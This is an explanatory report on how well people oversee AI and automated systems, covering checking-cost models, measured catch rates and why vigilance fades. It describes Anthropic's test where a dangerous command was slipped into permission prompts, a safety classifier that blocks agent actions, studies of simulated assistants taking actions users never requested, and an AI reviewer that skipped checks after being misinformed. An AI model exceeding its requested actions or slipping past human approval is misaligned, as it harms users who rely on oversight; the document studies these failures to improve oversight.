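Several of these results depend on the exponential formula for s, which assumes an unplanned search in which the clerk may look at the same line several times. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called this assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others, and extended Koopman's solution to other detection curves.

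With other curves, the logarithmic formula for the best check no longer holds, the escaped-error rate doesn't stay fixed as the machine improves, and the cost of over-trust changes. But with any curve, a clerk who trusts the program more checks for the same time or less and lets through at least as many errors.

Lijo also assumes that the clerk keeps reading for the full V minutes even after finding a mistake. If the clerk stops at the first one, slightly more mistakes get through when the program is better. They affect 0.60% of orders when the program gets 30% wrong and 0.84% when it gets 2% wrong.

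People often inspect things according to a plan. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) asked ten students to find faults on printed circuit boards, and varied the share of faulty boards and the costs involved. The students scanned each board systematically and stopped after one or two complete passes, which was the best policy in the economic model being tested. When they were looking for only one kind of fault, their search time depended only on which kind it was. In a later experiment, *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people also had to judge whether what they found was a defect. They adjusted these judgements to the odds and the costs, but often fell back on simple rules, such as always stopping after one pass. These are small studies, but they suggest that an overseer is more likely to read everything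 once than to read for 8.9 minutes.

If a single pass finds every fault, the choice is between a full check and no check. Factories faced this choice with deliveries of parts. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that, under certain conditions, a factory minimises its costs by inspecting either every part or none, a result that SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls the all-or-none rule. The factory should inspect everything if the share of bad parts is higher than:

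cost of inspecting one part ÷ cost of letting a bad part through

If an inspection costs $1 and a bad part on the production line costs $50, inspection breaks even when 2% of parts are bad. If 3% are bad, inspecting all of them saves an average of 50 cents per part. Inspecting half of them saves half as much, so partial inspection is never the best choice. Lijo's rule also has a threshold below which nobody should check. Above it, the check gets longer as the error rate rises, whereas Deming's inspector checks every part as soon as the threshold is passed.

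The all-or-none rule requires a stable process, and a cheap automated system may not be stable. If its errors affect whole batches, as when the program misread the date column, the clerk can compare one reminder with the original invoice each morning instead of checking all 400.

Deming's inspector also misses nothing. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, assumes a fallible reviewer for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers correct a machine error, accept one, change something that was right, or pass a doubtful case to someone else. With a catch rate of s and a false-cancel rate of f, a check that takes v minutes is worth doing when:

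qs(c − R) > v + (1 − q)fR

For the stock orders, suppose a check takes 8.9 minutes, catches 83% of errors and wrongly cancels 1% of correct orders. The check is worth doing if more than about 1.8% of orders are wrong. If a bored clerk spends the same 8.9 minutes but catches only 14% of errors, the threshold rises to about 11%. At an error rate of 5%, that clerk would spend nearly nine minutes checking each order to save an average of about four minutes.

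### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people. One AI model drafted briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked the drafts against the companies' official filings. Some drafts contained a seeded error, a mistake inserted on purpose to test whether the reviewer would catch it. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong, which is also the break-even point in Deming's rule.

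When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked everything in about half the reviews, and at 10% and above it checked everything in all of them. This pattern is much closer to all-or-none inspection than to Lijo's gradual formula. It wasn't quite optimal, because partial checks were useful too, with a single lookup catching about a third of the seeded errors.

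Over-trust had about the effect the model predicts. In one trial, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% were. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Based on the figures in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

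The trial didn't show the fixed rate of escaped errors, because nine lookups caught every seeded error. It is also weak evidence of how a clerk would behave. The reviewer was given the costs in its instructions and mostly did the arithmetic, whereas a clerk gets tired and rarely knows what an escaped error costs.

### When work piles up

So far, a minute of the clerk's time has cost one minute. During a backlog it costs more, because everything behind the current order has to wait as well. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts arriving at random times. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the risk that it is wrong, and then decides how long to check it. If θ (theta) is the cost of a minute of reviewing, including the delay to other work, and K is the loss from an escaped error, a draft deserves a check only if its risk is above:

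θκ/K

This is Lijo's threshold with an adjustable price for time, where κ is again the average time to find an error. Above the threshold, checking time grows with the logarithm of the risk, as in Lijo's formula.

The value of reviewers' time, θ, depends on the queue. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, so reviewers have more to check, the queue grows, and θ roughly triples. The risk above which a draft gets checked rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which would have been checked before, now goes through unchecked. Reviewers also spend less time on each draft they do check, leaving three times as much risk after the check. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how reviewers could check least carefully when drafts are at their worst, even if no one is lazy or biased. Bartolucci and Vivo add that people who submit bad items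 on purpose can learn to stay just below the threshold, so some checks should be random.

Errors that get past review can also lengthen the queue if the same team has to repair them. In another of the paper's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review, plus a long repair in 15% of cases, for an average total of 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because each long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only if doing the work by hand would keep the team busy more than about three-quarters of the time.

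In this model, drafts wait until someone checks them. A cancel-only system sends unread orders anyway, so when checkers fall behind, the catch rate drops and no queue forms.

### When the overseer chooses

The clerk may want to spend less time checking than the wholesaler would like. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. Workers choose the option that is best for them, and they bear the effort of checking but typically only part of the loss from a mistake.

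In the stock-order example, suppose the clerk bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to a wrong order, perhaps in apologetic phone calls. The clerk's own threshold for checking is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At an error rate of 5%, the clerk's best choice is to check nothing, even though the wholesaler would like an 8.9-minute check. The wholesaler could reward checking if it can observe the effort.

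In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers switch abruptly between the three ways of working. The benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so it's best to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in a worker's skill or in the AI can move the worker from one to the other. The switch becomes gradual if delegating gets harder as the share grows.

A better AI can therefore make results worse. In the paper's main illustration, a worker does a task correctly 75% of the time and the AI does so 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so delegating without checking loses 1.4 units on average. If doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, the worker keeps doing it. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7 units, which is less than the effort saved. A worker who is poor at checking then delegates everything,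 and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Such cases are more common when workers overestimate the AI.

Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. Over 38 cases, the clinician alone matched the experts' labels in 17, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. Using the AI cut the clinician's time by about a third. In the fitted model, nearly all the remaining time went on checking, but the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. That 9% estimate rests on a single extra correct case, so it could easily be far from the true rate.

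## How often do people catch the errors?

The wholesaler's cost-benefit calculation depends heavily on the catch rate, and few deployers know their own. The most direct way to measure it is to plant errors among the machine's ordinary work and count how many the overseers stop.

### One dangerous command

The largest such test involved Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked users to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Even if the tester approved it,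 nothing dangerous ran.

Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks the ones it judges harmful. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

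The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Having the testers check the commands it let through would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are likely causes, though testers who had such long sessions may have differed from the others in other ways.

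With this many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It's harder to know how well the figure applies outside the experiment. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. A developer whose own database is at risk might look harder, but people also usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because someone who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless as an overseer.

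Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) readily accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim to have stopped attacks on the agent. The classifier's 89% seems less certain than the human figure, though that doesn't make the testers' own result any better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous cases, found a significantly higher miss rate.

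### Commands and plans

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This figure doesn't measure how often people catch errors, because most of the commands are probably safe. Many users have also turned off some of the prompts, which is more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can do practically anything a shell command can. It isn't clear whether these last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules.

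A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, so nobody could catch an error at a prompt in those sessions. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and people caught 13.6% of them in the other three-quarters, they would catch about 10% overall. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

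Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read the plans, but the higher rejection rate doesn't mean they are thirteen times better at catching bad ones. They may reject a safe plan because they want something else, and the agent probably proposes unsuitable plans far more often than it attempts dangerous commands.

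There are several plausible reasons. A plan describes the proposed work in ordinary language before it begins, and the user knows best whether they want it. A request to approve a command interrupts the work, often in technical notation, and whether the command is dangerous may depend on something the prompt doesn't show, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of a file. Users also have more reason to change a plan, which gets them something closer to what they wanted, than to refuse a command, which holds up the task.

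People may also save their attention for what matters most to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their oversight varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. It recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out an entire approach. Rejecting a plan roughly does the latter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro who lets the agent run commands without his approval in all his coding work. But when it reviews other people's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. This is one anecdote from a vendor's customer story, though it fits the pattern.

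### Prompts in plain language

Describing each action's consequences should help if technical notation is part of the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

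The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of those the task required. They took about eight seconds over each decision, roughly the time the wholesaler's clerk has for each reminder.

That catch rate is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the conditions were much easier. Nearly two in five actions were wrong, the whole study took about eleven minutes, and participants had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. The rate also varied widely by action. Only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some participants may have wanted the call, so approving it wasn't necessarily an oversight.

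Another 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They even approved 24 of the 56 actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Participants in every group felt they had a lot of control.

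### Checking without finding

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do when they miss a mistake in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the check did not catch. They warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

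Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

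Carelessness in the usual sense doesn't explain most of the failures, because nearly everyone did some checking beyond the compulsory test.

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
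| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 fixed in other ways |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants who missed silent defects often never ran the test that would have exposed them, and in five cases they ran it but misread the result.

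A person with only a cancel option wouldn't have to fix the code, so the catch rate can include every defect that participants recognised or fixed. That rate is 32 of 71, or 45%, which is better than 39% but still leaves more than half of the defects in place.

Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often participants fixed a silent defect after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, it is a problem for any system that is usually right, because correct work will nearly always come between one error and the next, so an overseer made alert by one mistake would relax before the next.

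The evidence for this is thin, however. The 1-of-11 figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but when the two groups are combined, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. The study calls the result suggestive. Participants also improved after feedback. Once they had seen how they did on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may have contributed.

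### Doctors and drafts

Some of the most worrying results come from medicine, because the people checking are experts and mistakes can harm patients. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the 2025 study, reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four, and ninety per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. This was a simulation, so no patient would have received the replies.

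*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when given a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

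Checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This was probably easier than checking a reply to a patient, because errors were so common that reviewers could expect to find them, and because a misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

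*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used software that listened to their consultations and drafted the notes. Of these doctors, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation the software generated. They had been in the room and knew what the patient said, which made errors much easier to spot. But they could report only the errors they had noticed, so the survey can't show what share of all errors they caught.

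Clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported fully checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average. If errors were spread evenly and the clinicians caught every one in what they checked, they would catch 70% of them. They could catch more if they concentrated on the riskiest passages, or fewer if they read carelessly. Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors before checked more.

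When a person disagrees with a machine, the person is sometimes wrong. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the discrepancies were the human's mistake. An overseer who cancelled every output they disagreed with would have cancelled almost as many correct outputs as wrong ones.

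### The child-welfare hotline

The best-known evidence in favour of human oversight comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline began using software that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. Staff decided whether to send an investigator, but they needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a report that the software had flagged as "mandatory".

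For more than a year, a technical fault caused some scores to be wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how staff responded by comparing the scores shown with those the software should have produced. Staff investigated 66% of all reports flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken flags, even though this took extra effort.

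Staff did better when the software underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11–15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations were usually worthwhile. The county later provided services to more than half of the underestimated families investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

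This is encouraging, but unlike spotting a seeded error, it didn't require the staff to realise that a score was wrong. Someone who ignored the software and listened carefully to the caller would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. The staff clearly didn't ignore it altogether, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports after the software arrived, up from 58% before. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

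Staff also overrode many correct flags. They overrode 34% of all flags, not far below the 43% they overrode among mistaken ones. If a quarter of the flags were mistaken, for example, staff would have overridden about 31% of the correct ones. Some of those decisions were probably sensible, because a high score doesn't by itself show that a visit would help. But in a cancel-only system, a false-cancel rate of 31% would be a serious drawback.

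De-Arteaga and colleagues think three things helped staff catch the errors. Staff still had the caller's account. They could open the original records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, which might not be true of later recruits.

In a more recent field experiment with a similar tool, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomly varied whether teams of child-protection workers could see a risk score for each of 4,681 children. When teams could see the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the teams carried out about the same number of investigations. The teams didn't simply follow the software. Having the score made them no more likely to investigate the highest-scoring children, but they chose better among those children. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams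 with the score did at least as well as the algorithm would have alone, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

The workers discussed each case in a group of about five and knew about the new allegation, which the algorithm did not have. The gains came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team had noted uncertainty. Nothing happened to a family until the team had made a decision, so the experiment is good evidence for giving people a machine's advice but provides little evidence about letting a machine act while people watch.

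### What separates high from low catch rates

The measured rates range from about one error in seven to nearly nine in ten.

| Study | What people checked | Share of items with an error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One command per session | 14% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | AI suggestions on mammograms | 30% | 20–46% |
| PcMED Project | AI replies to patients | 22% | 33% |
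| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with silent defects | 33% | 39% fixed |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | "Mandatory" flags on hotline reports | Not reported | 43% |
| Yan | Actions of a personal assistant | 39% | 60% |
| *For the record* | Notes from speech recognition | 64% | 88% |

People tended to catch a larger share of errors where errors were more common, which makes sense because someone who regularly finds mistakes has a reason to keep looking. But the studies differ in many other ways, and frequent errors don't guarantee a high catch rate. In Huang and colleagues' chest X-ray example, the AI was wrong in 24 of 38 cases, but the clinician seems to have caught few of its errors.

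Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. In Yan's experiment, the same people using the same prompts caught between 12% and 79% of errors, depending on the action. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar spread between programming tasks. People usually catch errors that look obviously wrong, such as a public post about their travel plans, but often miss errors that look helpful or complete, or that only a particular test would expose. Skill also matters. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people respectively.

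People also catch errors more easily when they have information that the machine didn't use or couldn't corrupt. The hotline staff had the call and the original records, and the general practitioners had heard the patient. Anthropic's testers had only a line of text in the middle of a job. Amin and colleagues' model of information overlap predicts this difference.

Finally, the hotline staff had to reach a decision about every family, whereas someone approving commands mainly wants the work to continue. But being responsible for a decision doesn't make a large number of items easier to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look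 for the AI's particular weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases.

The wholesaler's clerk has most of these disadvantages. Only 2–5% of the reminders are wrong, and the wrong ones look just like the others. The clerk has nine seconds for each reminder and only the ledger that the program used. The clerk is therefore more likely to catch about 14% of the errors than about 60%. Providing that morning's bank statement, which would show the previous day's transfers, would probably help more than asking the clerk to pay closer attention.

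## Why does a rarely used cancel option stop working?

The wholesaler's clerk may check reminders well in the first week but badly after a year in which nearly all of them were right. The clerk's attention wanders, checking becomes less rewarding, the clerk gets worse at spotting mistakes, and the manager assigns the hour for checking to other work. Each cause needs separate evidence, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

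### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from experiments of this kind that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Spotting unlikely faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, though someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

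This applies most directly to an overseer with a stop button, who watches events go by. It applies less directly to the clerk, whose list stays on the screen until nine o'clock. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon disappears, and medical screening, in which the image remains until the expert moves on.

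Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching a picture for a target also miss it more often when targets are uncommon. Changing only how often targets appear can raise the share missed from 10% to 30–40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital breast-screening service's normal work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as one set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the same cancers during normal work. The six may have read more carefully because they knew the later session was research, but patients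 depend on how well radiologists read during normal work.

People may miss more targets because they get worse at telling a target from everything else, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift towards answering "nothing there", and no reliable change in people's ability to tell the difference.

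To see how much this shift can matter, suppose the clerk feels some suspicion about every reminder and cancels when it passes a cut-off. Suspicion follows a bell curve centred two standard deviations higher for wrong reminders than for right ones. The table uses the cut-off that gives the fewest total mistakes, counting an escaped error and a false cancel equally.

| Reminders that are wrong | Errors caught | Right reminders cancelled |
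|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

The clerk's judgement is equally good in all three rows. When only 2% of reminders are wrong, most faint suspicions are unfounded, so ignoring them keeps the total number of mistakes down. But an escaped error usually does more harm than a false cancel. If it does 49 times as much harm, the first row's cut-off is best even at 2%, and a clerk who has drifted to the last row's cut-off lets through far too many wrong reminders.

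In the experiments, the shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Someone who watches an agent's commands run one after another without trouble gets similar feedback, but a clerk who never hears what became of the reminders may shift less. The average effect is probably overstated, because small studies reported the most extreme results and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

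Unusual kinds of error may be the hardest to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs, who used data from a game where players look for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may have been harder to see for other reasons. If the pattern holds at work, a clerk could keep catching ordinary slips and still miss the rare error that costs $50 million.

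Researchers have had little success in reversing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one increased detection of rare targets. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

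### A machine that never changes

Most people who oversee software are doing something else at the same time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the gauges. Participants noticed the system's failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, a difference that emerged after about 20 minutes.

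*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch the ones the automation missed. The automation always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants, always caught 9 for others, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the rest. After 40 minutes, the people with the alternating system were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the others' catch rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The people used to constant reliability then improved, but they still caught a smaller share of malfunctions than the others.

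It made no significant difference whether the constant system missed two malfunctions every ten minutes or seven. In this experiment, people became inattentive because the system's reliability stayed the same, not because failures were rare. A fairly unreliable machine could therefore make its overseer inattentive too, as long as its failure rate is steady. Failures in the experiment were far more common than in most products people use, so it can't show what happens at one failure in a thousand.

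People caught the failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, regardless of how the automation behaved. This suggests that the wholesaler's clerk, who has an hour set aside for the list, is more likely to catch errors than a programmer who is thinking about something else when a prompt appears. Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, were also busy with another job.

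### Paying someone to look

A clerk who can pay attention may have little reason to do so. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call one version of this problem the human–AI contracting paradox: as a machine makes fewer errors, it costs more to motivate a person to keep checking it. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm might respond by putting off adopting better AI, running the AI unchecked and accepting the failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

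Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model an employer can't see how hard the overseer looks, so pay depends on whether the final output is right. The overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which leads to a catch rate of s(e). The only wrong outputs left are escaped errors, so the share of right outputs is:

1 − q(1 − s(e))

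In the simplest case the catch rate equals the effort, s(e) = e, and the effort costs the overseer e²/2 dollars per output. If the employer pays r dollars for each right output, the overseer's expected gain is:

r(1 − q + qe) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the overseer's expected pay at a rate of rq and the cost of effort at a rate of e. The overseer stops adding effort where the two rates are equal, so e = rq. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer has to offer r = 0.5/q.

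| Error rate (q) | Reward per right output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught | Cost of the effort per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | 50 | $95 | $2.50 |
| 1% | $50 | 5 | $9,950 | $25 |
| 0.1% | $500 | 0.5 | $999,500 | $250 |

Each time errors become ten times rarer, the cost of effort per error caught rises tenfold, but the pay per error caught rises about a hundredfold, because almost all of it is for outputs the machine got right by itself. An employer who could observe effort would need to pay only 12.5 cents per output at any error rate.

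Yin and colleagues show that when pay is proportional to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q, where q is the error rate. More elaborate pay schemes can slow this growth but not stop it. For an overseer who values each extra dollar equally, the minimum cost grows with the logarithm of 1/q, which triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

The theorem assumes that pay can't be negative. Suppose the employer could fine the overseer $500 for every escaped error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the overseer would again choose an effort of 0.5, and the expected fine would be only 25 cents per output. But few people would take such a job, and the employer would have to find the escaped errors.

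The theorem also fixes the number of outputs, which matters if the employer can reward a long run without an error. In the worked case, a single bonus of $824 for 1,000 outputs without an error would keep effort at 0.5 when q is 0.1%, at an average cost of about 50 cents per output. But someone would have to verify all 1,000 outputs, and an overseer who learned of an early mistake would have no reason to check the rest. Yin and colleagues prefer to pay for catching seeded errors, because the employer decides how often those occur.

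Real overseers differ somewhat from the one in the model, since most earn a salary and many take pride in their work or fear blame for a disaster. Extra money may also have less effect than the formula implies. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

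### Out of practice

Bainbridge wrote about operators in process plants, who were supposed to take over when the automatic controls failed. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when a fault occurs. Handling the fault is likely to require unusual actions and more skill than average. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

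The operators also lost touch with the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called in suddenly has to act without that knowledge. So does a user who has let an agent work for an hour and then gets 30 seconds to veto its next step.

To cancel a reminder, a person only has to recognise that it is wrong, but that ability can also fade, perhaps faster than manual skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator evidence that airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation retain their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand.

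The closest evidence on recognition comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

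If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the share of affected patients in whom the doctors found them fell by about a fifth. That would be a large loss of skill in three months, especially for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 procedures. But the study didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the change. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers dispute the causal interpretation and that the study's paper carries a correction. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

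New recruits may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were later worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

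### Better machines, more practice

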